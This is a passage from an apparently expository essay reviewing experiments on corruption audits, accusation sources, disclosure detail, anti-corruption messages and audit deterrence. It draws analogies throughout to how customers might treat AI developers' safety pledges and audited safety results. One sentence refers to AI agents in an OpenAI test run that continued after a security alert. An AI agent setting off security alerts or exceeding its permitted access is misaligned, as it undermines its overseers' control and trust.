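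The researchers based flyers on reports by Mexico's federal auditor about a fund for local infrastructure. They had the flyers delivered in 450 randomly chosen voting precincts in 12 municipalities and delivered nothing in another 1,910. Every flyer gave the amount the mayor had received from the fund and the amount spent. In 150 precincts, the flyer also had a pie chart showing the share spent corruptly, through fake receipts, overpayment and similar irregularities. That share ranged from 1% to 100% across municipalities. In the other 300, the chart showed either the share of the money spent or the share that went to poor areas.

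Compared with these placebo flyers, the corruption flyers reduced turnout by 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 52%. The mayor's party lost votes equal to 0.43% of registered voters, and the other parties lost 0.86%. The mayor's party stayed at about 34% of the votes cast, so the flyers gave the opposition no advantage.

Where flyers showed that the mayor had spent more than two thirds of the money corruptly, turnout fell by 7 points. The challengers lost 4.5 points and the mayor's party lost 2.6. Only two of the 12 municipalities were in this group, so the pattern may not hold in other badly run towns. Flyers that showed low corruption cut turnout by 1.8 points, and those that showed middling corruption had no clear effect.

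Chong and colleagues think that voters who learn of severe corruption stop believing that any politician can avoid it. They found some evidence for this in the challengers' previous jobs. The flyers lowered support for challengers by 3.6 points where the challenger had been a state legislator, a group Mexicans have a low opinion of, and by 0.6 points elsewhere. This comparison is also weak, since it rests on three municipalities.

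### When bad news helps the incumbent

In a second Mexican experiment, reported in *Priors Rule*, Arias, Larreguy and colleagues (2022) worked with a civic group to give out leaflets with audit results before the 2015 elections, in a study of 678 precincts in 26 municipalities. The leaflets gave the share of the same federal fund that the municipality had spent on unauthorised projects or on projects that did not help the poor. Although this share averaged 21%, the leaflets raised the vote share of the mayor's party by about two points.

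Arias and colleagues explain this with a model in which voters compare the news with what they expected. In the model, a voter's preference for the mayor's party is

loyalty to that party − misspending expected from it + misspending expected from the challenger.

Voting takes time and effort, so people vote only if they prefer one party by more than some minimum amount.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a voter has a loyalty of 10 points to the mayor's party, expects both parties to misspend 40% of the money, and votes only if she prefers one party by at least 8 points. She prefers the mayor's party by 10 points, so she votes for it. She then gets a leaflet and moves her estimate halfway to the published figure.

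If the leaflet reports 20%, she now expects 30%, and her preference for the mayor's party rises to 20 points. If it reports 60%, she expects 50%, her preference falls to zero, and she stays at home. If it reports 80%, she expects 60%, prefers the challenger by 10 points, and votes for the challenger. So a leaflet reporting that 20% of the money was misspent can help the mayor's party, moderately bad news can reduce turnout, and very bad news can get people to turn out for the challenger.

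The results fit this account reasonably well. In *When Does Information about Corruption Help or Hurt Incumbent Parties?*, a research brief on the experiment, Reardon reports that the mayor's party gained where the leaflet reported less than 35% misspent, a low figure given what voters expected. Turnout fell by around one point where the figure was between 20% and 30% and rose by about half a point where it was zero or above 50%.

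The weak point is how Arias and colleagues measured expectations. They could not afford a survey before the leaflets went out, so after the election they interviewed voters in precincts without leaflets and used those voters' beliefs instead. The leaflets did not change the average belief about the mayor's party, so better opinions of the party can't explain the average gain of two points. The researchers suggest that the leaflets made voters more certain about the party, and that cautious voters prefer a party they feel sure about, though Reardon describes the analysis behind this explanation as exploratory. If the explanation is right, an audited safety result that matched customers' expectations might help a developer in the same way.

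Arias and colleagues argue that their model could also explain the earlier Mexican result, if voters in 2009 had expected particularly heavy corruption. I doubt it explains everything.

In the basic version of the model, voters treat the two parties' honesty as unrelated, so bad news about the mayor's party can never reduce the challenger's vote. But in the two worst municipalities of 2009, the challengers lost more than the mayor's party did. The model can explain this only if voters judged the other parties by the mayor's conduct, as Chong and colleagues suggest.

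### What the pooled trials found

One experiment in one country can mislead, and journals tend to prefer striking results. Dunning, Grossman and colleagues (2019) tried to address both problems in *Voter information campaigns and political accountability*. Independent teams planned seven similar field trials and published a joint analysis plan before they had any data. They completed six, one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico and two in Uganda. The Mexican trial was the leaflet experiment by Arias and colleagues, so the two sets of findings are not independent.

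Within the two months before an election, each team privately gave voters information, by flyer, text message or video, about how the politicians in office had performed compared with others. In three trials the information came from outside audits, and in the others it covered topics such as attendance in parliament or the quality of public services. Most teams first asked voters what they believed, to separate those who would get good news from those who would get bad news.

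Neither good nor bad news had a detectable effect on support for the incumbent. The estimated effect was +0.6 percentage points for good news (95% confidence interval −2.0 to +3.2) and +0.4 points for bad news (−2.8 to +3.5). Turnout did not change overall either. Dunning and colleagues reran the analysis in 18,886 versions, each with a different combination of reasonable choices, and the effect on vote choice was statistically significant in fewer than 1% of them.

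The voters had something to learn, because their beliefs about a politician's record were almost unrelated to the actual record (a correlation of 0.05). But on average the information did not change their view of the politicians' honesty or effort, so it failed before it could affect a vote. In some of the trials many people seem not to have understood the information, and it worked no better among people who considered its source credible. Other experiments test directly how much the source of an accusation matters.

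Boas, Hidalgo and Melo (2019) ran the Brazilian trial and asked in *Norms versus Action* why voters there fail to punish misconduct. In the trial, telling people about their own mayors had no detectable effect on how they voted.

*Corruption Information and Vote Share* (Incerti, 2020) combined the experiments on this subject and found that corrupt candidates lost about 32 points in survey experiments but about zero in field experiments during real elections. Incerti suspects that people in surveys give the respectable answer, and that they lose nothing by rejecting an invented politician. He also thinks the field experiments may miss a real effect, because their messages were weak and did not always reach people.

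Failed delivery can't explain much of the gap. In nine of the 12 municipalities in the 2009 Mexican experiment, the flyers reached about 93% of their targets. If everyone who received one had reacted like a survey respondent, the mayor's party would have lost around 30 points, but it lost less than half a point. Inattention could explain more, but it could shrink a 32-point survey effect to 2 points on its own only if just one person in 16 took in the information. The rest of the gap probably exists because people don't vote the way they say they would in surveys. Surveys in which customers promise to abandon an AI product after a bad safety report should be discounted for the same reason, though nobody knows by how much.

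### Why Brazil's audits seem to have done more

The findings disagree partly because Ferraz and Finan's main result is a mayor's chance of re-election, while the field trials measured votes. A few votes can decide an election, so the chance of re-election can change a lot when votes change little. Ferraz and Finan also found that, among mayors who ran again, each extra violation cut the winning margin by 3.4 points, the same drop as if 1.7 of every 100 voters had switched from the mayor to the closest rival. The six pooled trials were likely to detect an effect only if about five voters in 100 changed their choice, so they could have missed a change of this size.

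For AI, this means a small response can matter when a decision is close. A business customer torn between two suppliers might choose based on an incident report that would not sway anyone else.

Media coverage is probably the most important remaining difference. The Brazilian audits went to radio stations and rival candidates, who could repeat the findings for weeks, while a leaflet arrives once. Arias and colleagues cite a separate study of Mexican audits in which voters punished corruption more where more local broadcasters covered the news. People who hear a broadcast can also expect their neighbours to have heard it, which could help them unite behind one challenger. Three of the pooled trials tested part of this idea by presenting the information in public. Good news had a large effect in those trials, but bad news did not, and one trial accounted for most of the result. The evidence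 for publicity therefore comes mainly from comparing places with and without local media, which is weaker than the evidence from the lottery.

Timing seems to matter less. The 2009 flyers went out after the legal end of campaigning, so no party could use the findings in its campaign, while many Brazilian challengers had months to do so. Yet Ferraz and Finan found that audits published just before the election had about the same effect as earlier ones.

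Voters also had different choices. In Brazil the corrupt mayor was on the ballot, while in Mexico only the mayor's party was. That may have weakened the response in Mexico, but perhaps not by much, because 74% of the voters whom Arias and colleagues surveyed thought a corrupt mayor's party would probably put up another corrupt candidate. How hard it is to switch may matter more. A voter with strong ties to a party, or with no better party to turn to, can believe an audit and still vote as before. Someone who has built their work around one chatbot might similarly believe a damaging safety disclosure and keep using it.

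Resignation is the most worrying explanation, because it would mean that disclosure can backfire. Chong and colleagues report that Bauhr and Grimes, in work that led to *Indignation or Resignation* (2014), found that greater government transparency made people in highly corrupt countries less likely to vote. That comparison can't establish the cause, because countries differ in many ways besides transparency. The 2009 flyer experiment is better evidence of resignation, since it was randomised and challengers lost votes too. But Arias and colleagues found little sign that severe cases reduced people's confidence in elections as a way to choose competent politicians, and their most extreme cases raised turnout slightly. Resignation may well occur where no party looks clean, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the usual response.

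### Audits compared with pledges

None of these experiments compared an audit with a general promise. In Brazil the comparison group's audits came too late for voters to use, and in the pooled trials the comparison group received nothing. The 2009 flyer experiment comes closest, because its placebo groups also received official spending figures. Those figures did not detectably change votes and the corruption figures did, so voters responded to the subject of the figures. But the placebo flyers were also specific, so they don't show how voters would respond to a general promise.

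Candidates in every group had presumably been promising honest government. If so, the studies measure what an audit adds for people who have already heard such pledges. The Brazilian estimates suggest this effect can be large when the news is surprising and widely repeated. The studies don't show what would happen if a candidate, or an AI company, published a pledge instead of a detailed claim.

Another difference is that Brazil's mayors did not choose whether auditors came, which accounts they opened or when the results came out, whereas an AI developer usually decides whether to test its system, what to test for and when to publish. Voters could therefore treat a clean audit as evidence that the mayor was honest, but customers who read a developer's own favourable test results have to wonder what it left out.

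## What changes when the source or the detail of a claim varies

Unlike a mayor's promise, Brazil's audit reports came from an agency that gained nothing from the mayor's defeat, and they named the road, the contractor and the price. Most studies of disclosure change the source and the detail together, so they can't show which one people respond to. That matters to an AI company deciding whether to hire an outside auditor or write a more detailed report. A few experiments come closer to separating the two effects by changing mainly the source or mainly the detail.

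### The same accusation from two sources

Weitz-Shapiro and Winters, in *Can Citizens Discern?* (2017), kept an accusation the same and changed its source. In May 2013 a Brazilian polling company interviewed 2,002 people in 25 of the country's 27 states. Each heard about an invented mayor, Carlos, who was running for re-election after four years of good growth and better health services. Some heard nothing about corruption, and others heard that Carlos was known not to take bribes. The rest heard that he or his city's officials had accepted bribes when awarding contracts. Some of them heard that the accusation came from a federal audit, others that it came from the opposition party, and a smaller group heard only that it was "well known in the city".

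Respondents then rated how likely they were to vote for Carlos, from 1 (not at all likely) to 4 (very likely). The average was 3.38 without an accusation, 2.37 when the accusation came from the opposition, 2.18 when it had no named source, and 2.07 when it came from the audit. The gap between the audit and the opposition is statistically significant at the 1% level. Weitz-Shapiro and Winters had expected this gap, because an opposition party gains from a mayor's defeat whether or not the accusation is true.

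The source mattered less than the accusation itself. An accusation from the opposition party did more than three quarters as much damage as one from an audit. Many Brazilians think corruption is common, so they may have found the charge plausible whoever made it. Weitz-Shapiro and Winters add that a party that accused every mayor would soon lose all credibility, so voters can reasonably give some weight to a party that is sometimes right. Safety pledges are more like the accusations of a party that accuses everyone, since nearly every AI developer makes them.

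Education made a difference to how people treated the two sources. The table shows the average likelihood of voting for Carlos on the same four-point scale. (The gaps come from unrounded figures.)

| Schooling | Accusation from the opposition | Accusation from a federal audit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than primary | 2.13 | 2.18 | −0.05 |
| Primary | 2.26 | 2.01 | 0.25 |
| Middle school | 2.46 | 2.16 | 0.31 |
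| Secondary | 2.41 | 2.07 | 0.34 |
| Some university or other tertiary | 2.44 | 1.97 | 0.47 |

The least educated respondents did not distinguish between the sources, but only 117 of them heard one of these accusations, so the survey could have missed a modest difference. The contrast between the bottom and top rows is only marginally significant (p = 0.06). The gap did not rise steadily with political knowledge. It was 0.26 among people who answered neither of two factual questions correctly, 0.14 among those who answered one, and 0.51 among those who answered both.

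Most of the education effect came from doubt about the opposition. People with at least a middle-school education were more willing than people with less education to vote for a mayor whom the opposition had accused (2.44 against 2.23), but the two groups reacted almost identically to the audit (2.09 against 2.06). If AI customers behave the same way, expert buyers will differ from ordinary users mainly in how much they discount a company's own claims, and both groups will trust an auditor about equally.

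A source can also be more believable on one subject than on another. Weitz-Shapiro and Winters give the example of a Republican-leaning US newspaper, which is more credible when it accuses a Republican of wrongdoing than when it accuses a Democrat. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's admission that its staff let a test run continue after a security alert is easier to believe than its assurance that the agents meant no harm.

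Interviewers apparently did not use the versions in a fully random order. The groups were still similar on the characteristics the researchers could compare, and the results held after controlling for them. The bigger reservation is that Carlos was fictional, and a trial that Boas and colleagues ran with real Brazilian mayors found no detectable effect on votes.

### Argentina, Colombia and ten cities

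In *Information credibility and responses to corruption* (2018), Winters and Weitz-Shapiro repeat their experiment in Argentina, with an independent non-governmental organisation (NGO) in place of the federal audit. They call it a successful replication, and the average result did point the same way. About 82% of respondents would vote for the mayor if they heard no accusation, 46% if the opposition accused him and 38% if the NGO did. The 8-point difference between the two accusers just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

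The detailed results are less reassuring. Only some respondents were told the mayor's party. Among those who were not, whose version is closest to the Brazilian original, the source made almost no difference: 37% supported the mayor after the NGO's accusation and 39% after the opposition's. Winters and Weitz-Shapiro found that people who heard this version remembered it less well, and they speculate that Argentines need a party label to hold their attention. The gap in support between the two sources was again larger among people with some tertiary education (18 points) than among the rest (5 points). Unlike in Brazil, the best-informed quarter of the sample hardly distinguished between the sources.

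The Argentine replication therefore supports the Brazilian result only in part. It also tested whether party loyalty stops people from weighing the source. Supporters of the mayor's party and of the rival party, like other respondents, gave slightly more weight to the NGO than to the opposition, but each party's group had only 30 to 40 people, too few to show much.

In *Says Who?*, Botero, Castro Cornejo and colleagues (2015) gave respondents in Colombia a description of a fictional candidate for congress accused of corruption. They varied whether the accusation came from a court, an NGO that monitors elections or the leading national newspaper. The newspaper's accusation reduced support for the candidate, and trust in him, more than the NGO's or the court's did, although the court was the most official source. The newspaper had no such advantage among people who trusted courts or NGOs more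 than newspapers.

Less educated Colombians responded especially strongly when the accusation came from the newspaper. Botero and colleagues suspect that these respondents knew little about NGOs and had mixed feelings about judges. The accusation also made the candidate look less trustworthy, but not less competent.

Weitz-Shapiro and Winters object that none of the three Colombian sources in this experiment had a reason to lie, so the differences in the results show which institutions people like, and liking a source doesn't make it accurate. The distinction is fair, but a company that wants people to believe an audit has to consider both whether the auditor has reason to tell the truth and whether people like it. METR may have good reasons to tell the truth about an AI model, but most chatbot users have probably never heard of it. A newspaper they already read might convince them more easily,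 even if it only repeats METR's findings.

People do not always react more strongly to a source they find more credible. In *Media Credibility and Voter Penalization of Corrupt Politicians in Latin America*, van Klaveren, Murshed and Papyrakis (2024) used a 2018 survey in ten large cities to compare corruption reports from state auditors, newspapers, and named and anonymous journalists on social media. Respondents found both kinds of social media report less credible than reports from auditors or newspapers, but only the anonymous reports left them less willing to vote against the politician than auditor or newspaper reports did. Reports from named journalists seem to have harmed the politician about as much as reports from auditors.

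### More detail about AI on Kickstarter

Studies of bribery accusations show little about the effect of detail, because the researchers kept the wording short and nearly constant. One exception is whom the accusation blames. Winters and Weitz-Shapiro (2015), in *Who's in charge here?*, report that voters distinguish between scandals that implicate the mayor directly and scandals among city officials. Naming the mayor makes an accusation more specific but also shifts the blame, so we can't attribute the result to specificity alone.

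Two studies from 2026 vary how much an organisation says about whether and how it used AI to make something. Neither concerns whether the AI was safe, but both are useful here because readers faced a statement from an interested party and had little way to check it.

Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money to projects that mostly don't exist yet, has required creators since 29 August 2023 to declare whether and how they used AI. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, studied 35,832 projects from the year before the rule and the year after it. They identified AI-related projects by keyword, then compared the change in those projects' funding and number of backers with the change for other projects. After the rule, AI-related projects raised 39.8% less money and attracted 23.9% fewer backers than they otherwise would have.

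A general slump on Kickstarter can't explain this, because it would have affected the other projects too. A general turn against AI that year could explain it, although the two groups had followed similar trends before the rule.

Wang and Liang then had an AI model, GPT-4o-mini, rate how clear, specific and technically descriptive each AI statement was. Compared with similar projects that declared no AI, those with a vaguer statement had about 67% fewer backers and those with a more explicit one about 43% fewer (calculated from the published coefficients). More explicit statements were also associated with a smaller loss of funding. Saying more about the AI therefore seems to have reduced the loss, but much of it remained. However, creators chose their own wording, and someone who can explain their use of AI clearly may also run a better project.

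Wang and Liang took a real disclosure from Kickstarter and had ChatGPT rewrite it, making an explicit version vague or a vague one explicit. They recruited people online and showed each person one version. On a seven-point scale, willingness to pledge averaged 4.8 for the explicit version and 3.2 for the vague one.

The explicit version worked mostly by making the creator look capable. Ratings of the creator's competence rose from 3.8 to 5.8, while suspicion of "AI washing" (making deceptive claims about AI) fell by less, from 2.9 to 2.1. In the statistical breakdown, about three quarters of the effect on pledges came through perceived competence alone. Readers seem to have concluded that someone who could describe the process that well knew what they were doing, though they may not have become much surer that the statement was true.

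Wang and Liang ran similar tests of tone. A personal, sincere-sounding statement scored 4.3 for willingness to pledge, against 2.7 for an impersonal one, a gap as large as the one detail produced. A gushing statement scored 3.2, against 4.6 for a more restrained one. An honest manner therefore won about as much support as specific information, and is easier for a dishonest creator to imitate.

All of these pledges were hypothetical, and the analysis of detail includes only 67 people. It excludes those who did not notice whether their version was explicit or vague. Excluding them would normally make an effect look bigger than it is in practice, but Wang and Liang say the results are similar with everyone included.

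### More detail about AI in the news

In a small experiment on news articles, more detailed disclosure seemed to do harm. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, 2026) recruited 40 people around a research campus and gave them short articles from a fictional news outlet. Everyone first read four articles with no statement about AI. One group then read eight articles with a single line, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The other group's articles had a paragraph with a list of what the AI had done, a statement that a human editor had reviewed the text, and an address for reporting errors.

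After each set of four articles, participants decided whether they would subscribe to the outlet. The share who said yes was 50% with no statement, 44% with the one-line statement and 28% with the paragraph. The drop from 50% to 28% was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). It was significant when AI had written most of the article, where the rate was 22% (four of 18 people). Detailed statements also lowered trust in lifestyle articles but not in political ones.

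Some of the decline could be due to the order of the sessions, because the articles without a statement always came first and people may have got bored with the outlet. Boredom would not explain why the paragraph did worse than the single line, since both groups saw their statements in the same later sessions. But the groups had only 16 and 18 people, so that difference might be due to chance.

Participants also checked sources more often when the statement was longer. They could spend tokens to see where an article came from, and they spent about 0.31 per article with no statement, 0.42 with one line and 0.46 with the paragraph. In interviews, more of them said they checked out of interest in the topic than out of distrust. More checking may be good for a news outlet, even if fewer readers subscribe.

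About two thirds of the participants said they preferred the detailed statement, even though it seems to have made them less likely to subscribe. This makes sense, because people can want to know a fact and then dislike it. So a company can't predict how customers will act on information by asking whether they want it.

Prajod and colleagues left six of the original 40 participants out of their results because they admitted to missing or skipping a statement in at least one session, despite being told to read it. Several others compared long disclosures to the cookie notices that people accept without reading.

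The two studies may differ because the extra detail told people different things. On Kickstarter, it showed that the creator had thought about how to use AI. In the news experiment, it told readers that a machine had drafted the article and synthesized the facts, which many of them disliked. Wang and Liang found the same dislike in another test, where willingness to pledge was 1.9 for a project that relied heavily on AI and 4.6 for one that used it lightly.

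Detail in a system card could attract buyers or put them off. A section on how the developer tests its models might make the company look competent, while forty examples of the model misbehaving might frighten buyers away, even if a competitor that published nothing had a worse model. Detail will probably persuade people to buy only when it is good news or makes the company look capable.

### General messages about a problem

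Safety pledges are general, so the effects of general messages by themselves matter here. Many such messages have been tested in anti-corruption campaigns, because governments and charities spend millions on posters and broadcasts that condemn corruption without accusing anyone specific.

In *The Curse of Good Intentions* (2021), Cheeseman and Peiffer showed people in Lagos, Nigeria, one of five anti-corruption messages. About 1,200 people then played a game for real money in which they could bribe a referee to get ahead of a rival. The messages largely failed to discourage bribery. According to U4, an anti-corruption research centre, three of the five made people more likely to pay the bribe.

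The harm was concentrated among people who already thought corruption was widespread. Cheeseman and Peiffer explain this as a collective action problem. Refusing to pay a bribe has drawbacks and achieves little if everyone else is paying, so a reminder of how common bribery is can make honesty feel pointless. Even an upbeat message can remind people of the problem. Among those who thought corruption was less common, most messages had no effect, but one linking corruption to the taxes people pay made them less likely to bribe.

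Other trials have had similar results. SOC ACE (2024), a research programme on corruption and organised crime, counted nine studies that tested a total of 19 anti-corruption messages, and only two of the messages had the desired effect. Cheeseman (2022) reports in *Why efforts to fight corruption can undermine the social contract* that, in another Lagos experiment, four of five messages weakened people's belief that they have a duty to pay tax.

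The few messages that have helped seem to relate to the audience's own life. Besides the tax message in Lagos, Cheeseman and Peiffer describe a survey in Port Moresby, Papua New Guinea, in which people became more willing to report corruption after reading that it was a local issue. Messages about the rule of law, religious leaders' criticism and the extent of corruption had no such effect. So a message's subject may matter as much as its precision, and a customer might care more about a vague statement on their own medical records than about an exact score on a hacking test.

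The Lagos result is only a loose guide to AI safety pledges. The campaigns asked people to change their own behaviour, whereas an AI company makes promises about its own. The comparison group saw no message, so the result can't show that a specific message would have done better. Still, it suggests that another promise to be careful could produce the kind of resignation that Chong and colleagues suspected among Mexican voters, at least in people who already think every AI company cuts corners.

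### Detail that nobody can check

The evidence that the source matters is stronger than the evidence that detail matters. The Brazilian experiment used a large national sample and kept the accusation the same, and surveys in other Latin American countries also found that the source makes a difference, though the result in Argentina was mixed. The effect is moderate, and all the evidence for it comes from what people said about imaginary politicians. The Kickstarter evidence on detail involves real money, but the creators chose their own wording. The randomised tests of detail are very small and point in opposite directions.

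Detail can probably persuade even people who can't check it. Wang and Liang point out that Kickstarter's backers lack the audited accounts and outside verification that other investors rely on, yet readers of the explicit statement were still more willing to pledge. In principle, their response could be sensible. Suppose half of all creators are competent, and 80% of the competent ones can write a clear technical statement, compared with 40% of the others. Someone who reads a clear statement should then be about 67% confident that its author is competent, even without checking it.

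A clear statement is evidence of its author's competence only if incompetent people find clear statements harder to write, and ChatGPT can now write one for anybody. Readers who don't allow for that will trust the author too much. Similarly, a precise refusal rate that nobody can check could win customers even if the company never ran the test.

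## How officials and firms behave when inspection results will be published

In most of the election experiments, voters barely reacted to information about corruption. Publishing it could still be worthwhile, because a mayor who expects auditors to find stolen money and tell the town may steal less. If the mayor steals nothing, voters have nothing to punish, so a study of votes would find no effect even though the prospect of publication had prevented the theft.

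This is deterrence, and it depends on what the official expects to lose. That might be votes, but it might also be money, freedom or a job. As with a company tempted to make a false safety claim, stealing pays if the gain exceeds the expected loss, which is the chance of detection times the penalty. Here the chance of detection has two parts:

chance of detection = chance of an audit × chance that the audit proves the theft.

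Suppose an official could steal $1,000 and the penalty is $4,000. If there is a 4% chance of an audit and auditors can prove half of all thefts, the expected loss is $80, so stealing pays. If the audit is certain, the expected loss rises to $2,000, which is more than the official would gain. But if auditors can prove only one theft in ten, the expected loss is $400 even when the audit is certain, so stealing still pays.

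Inspection can change behaviour even if the public never sees the results. Most audit programmes both inspect and publish, so it is hard to tell which of the two has the effect.

### The threat of an audit in Java

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested the effect of threatening an audit in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village had about $8,800 for the work, more than its usual annual budget. Government auditors normally visited about 4% of these projects. Before building started, officials in 283 randomly chosen villages learned that auditors would certainly come and would present their findings at an open village meeting.

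Olken then estimated the missing money as the gap between what each village said it had spent and what its road should have cost. To estimate that cost, engineers dug ten samples out of each road to see how much material it contained, and surveyors asked about local prices and wages. Some sand blows away even when nobody steals, so Olken also built four short test roads to measure normal losses.

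About 27.7% of the money went missing in villages without the audit threat and 19.2% in villages with it. The difference of 8.5 points just misses statistical significance (p = 0.058). Including culverts, walls and similar works raises the difference to 9.1 points, which is significant. In the least favourable version of the analysis, the drop is 4.8 points for the road alone and could be due to chance.

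The final audits took place in September 2004, after the engineers had finished measuring. During construction, auditors had visited one village in each audited subdistrict to show that the threat was real. Those villages did not differ significantly from the ones still waiting for their first visit, so the threat of an audit seems to have been enough to change behavior.

Even so, about a fifth of the money disappeared in villages that knew auditors were coming. The auditors found faults in 90% of these villages, but mostly in the paperwork. For example, 38% of villages had not followed the rules for choosing suppliers. Missing paperwork rarely proves theft, and village officials were rarely prosecuted. They mainly risked embarrassment, having to return money in public, or losing an election. The threat of an audit worked best where the village head faced an election within two years, and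 there missing spending fell to about 6%.

Every village in the audit group expected both an inspection and a public meeting, so Olken can't separate their effects. A second experiment in the same villages suggests that public attention by itself does little. Olken sent out 300 or 500 invitations per village to the meetings where officials explained their spending. Attendance rose by about 40%, but missing money fell by only two or three percentage points, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. Theft of wages did fall, by 14 to 22 points depending on the analysis. Olken suspects that workers came to the meetings to defend their own pay, while nobody had much reason to dispute spending on materials such as gravel.

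Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, re-examined this experiment and found that inviting villagers to take part greatly reduced missing spending only where there was no audit. They argue that people stop monitoring officials when they believe a competent auditor is doing it. AI users may likewise check a chatbot's answers less carefully after reading that an outside laboratory has tested it.

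### Prosecutors and voters in Brazil

Brazilian mayors had more reason than Indonesian village heads to fear prosecution, because prosecutors and police also received the audit reports. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, tested whether an audit reduced a town's corruption by the time auditors returned. Because outsiders can see a town's corruption only when auditors visit, the researchers compared towns on their first audit with towns on at least their second, all chosen in the same lottery draw. They relied on the lottery to make the two groups alike.

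Towns with an earlier audit had 7.9% fewer acts of corruption, but not detectably fewer cases of mismanagement, such as badly completed forms. The average town received R$15 million a year in federal money, and about 30% of the audited money had been lost. If losses fall in proportion to the number of corrupt acts, an earlier audit saved about R$355,000 per town per year.

An earlier audit mattered, probably because it led mayors to think another was more likely, even though it was not. Mayors had to guess their chances of being audited because the government held anywhere from one to seven lotteries a year.

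Evidence from neighbouring towns supports this explanation. In towns with an AM radio station, corruption was 7.5% lower for each neighbouring town already audited. In towns with local television it was 10.4% lower, and in towns without local media there was no effect. A neighbour's audit did not change a town's own finances or laws, so the most likely explanation is that the town's mayor heard the news and worried. In March 2010, police arrested the mayor of Satubinha after auditors found that he had diverted money from more than 23 contracts. According to a local activist's blog, the mayor of nearby São Bento left town in a small plane when the radio announced the arrest.

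Avis and colleagues describe another experiment, in which the audit agency told 120 towns in May 2009 that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, a year later. This raised each town's chance of an audit by about 20 percentage points, and the share of purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%.

Mayors had good reason to worry about the courts, because an audit raised the chance of a later anti-corruption police operation or a conviction of the mayor by about 20%, and by about 35% in towns with their own judicial district. Across Brazil, the number of mayors convicted of misconduct and barred from office rose from fewer than 50 in 2004 to more than 400 in 2009, though the audits explain only part of that increase.

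Avis and colleagues tested whether mayors feared prosecutors or voters more by using Brazil's limit of two consecutive terms for mayors. Second-term mayors have no re-election to lose, so if votes were the main threat, audits should have reduced corruption more among first-term mayors. They found no significant difference. Their statistical model of mayors' and voters' choices attributes a 13.8% fall in corruption to legal and other non-electoral costs and a 5.3% fall to fear of losing an election. Voters' replacement of bad mayors with better ones accounts for less than 0.1%. Legal and other non-electoral costs therefore explain about 72% of the total fall, and voters explain 28%.

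The 72% overstates the role of the courts because it covers damage to a mayor's reputation and every other cost except lost votes. Publicity may therefore account for some of it. The estimates are also imprecise. Before using the model, the researchers calculated that, given the margin of error, better mayors might have reduced corruption by as much as 15%.

The tiny effect of replacing mayors is consistent with Ferraz and Finan's finding that voters in Brazil punished corrupt mayors. Only about 30% of the mayors in the later study were in their second term, and only a tenth of those had been audited in their first. Voters' choices could therefore have mattered a good deal in those few towns without changing the national average much.

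Elections seem to have mattered more in Java, where prosecutions were rare, and the courts more in Brazil, where prosecutions were common. Officials seem to respond to whichever penalty they expect. An AI company whose customers stay after a bad safety report would likewise respond mainly to the risk of a fine or a lawsuit.

### What publication adds to inspection

A study can isolate the effect of publication if everyone in it is inspected but the public hears about only some of the results, or hears about some too late. Puerto Rico's government has audited municipalities routinely since the 1950s and passes the findings to the media, according to *Does Exposing Corrupt Politicians Reduce Corruption?* (Bobonis and Cámara Fuertes, 2009), an early version of the research. *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians* (Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe, 2016) compares municipalities whose results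 came out before an election with those whose results came out after it.

Avis and colleagues estimate that corruption was 67% lower where audit results came out before the election. The reduction was probably so large partly because the audits were routine, so mayors could anticipate them and behave well at the right time.

The improvement did not last. When auditors returned, the municipalities with early results were no less corrupt than the others, although their mayors had won re-election more often. *The Dynamic Effects of Information on Political Corruption* (Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe, 2011) explains why. Voters can't see what a mayor does day to day, so they judge by reputation, and a mayor who has just earned a good reputation can steal more in the next term before voters turn against him. An AI company with an excellent safety evaluation might similarly become less careful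 once customers trust it.

Kessler, Bobonis and Zhao (2023), in *Norms of Corruption in Politicians’ Malfeasance*, report that audits in Puerto Rico reduced corruption in the audited municipality for a short time but had substantial negative effects on neighbouring ones. In Brazil, audits had the opposite effect on neighbours. Kessler and colleagues think social norms about corruption explain the Puerto Rican pattern, so it may be specific to the island.

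The best evidence on firms comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator. In 2009 it began issuing press releases about workplaces with serious violations. According to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*, the releases covered any violation that resulted in a fine of at least $40,000 and went to local media and trade publications. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this cutoff to test the effect of publicity. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, except that OSHA publicises only the first fine. If other workplaces nearby become safer after the first fine but not after the second, publicity is the likely reason.

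Other workplaces complied better with safety rules and had fewer injuries. Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release does. A trade-press article, JLC's *Study*, reports that the improvement was 73%, more than if OSHA had inspected each of the nearby workplaces itself.

Johnson suggests that employers feared their workers' reactions more than their customers'. Workers who read about a dangerous plant might ask for higher pay, complain or leave, all of which are expensive for the employer. The American Economic Association, in an article about the study, warns that weaker unions and the decline of local news could reduce the effect. AI companies may be more exposed than most to this pressure because they compete hard for a small number of researchers, some of whom care a lot about safety.

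The table shows what each of these four studies compared.

| Study | What both groups had | What only one group had |
|---|---|---|
| Olken, Indonesia | Money for a village road | The certainty of an audit and a public meeting |
| Avis and colleagues, Brazil | An audit in the same lottery | An earlier audit, with its publicity and legal consequences |
| Bobonis and colleagues, Puerto Rico | Routine audits and published results | Results before the election |
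| Johnson, United States | An inspection and a fine of similar size | A press release |

Johnson's comparison best separates the effect of publication from that of inspection. The Puerto Rican comparison shows what publishing in time for an election adds, but not what would happen if the results stayed secret. In Java and Brazil, inspection and publication were combined.

More publicity does not always increase deterrence, though. Avis and colleagues used their model to estimate the effect of giving every Brazilian town a local radio station that reported on neighbouring audits. Corruption would fall by only 2.4% among first-term mayors and 1.3% among second-term mayors, because some mayors would learn that audits were rarer than they had feared. OSHA's press releases may have worked better partly because they reported only bad news, so employers never learned from them that their neighbours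 had passed. If every AI company published its test results, some might likewise discover that their rivals were no more careful than they were.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

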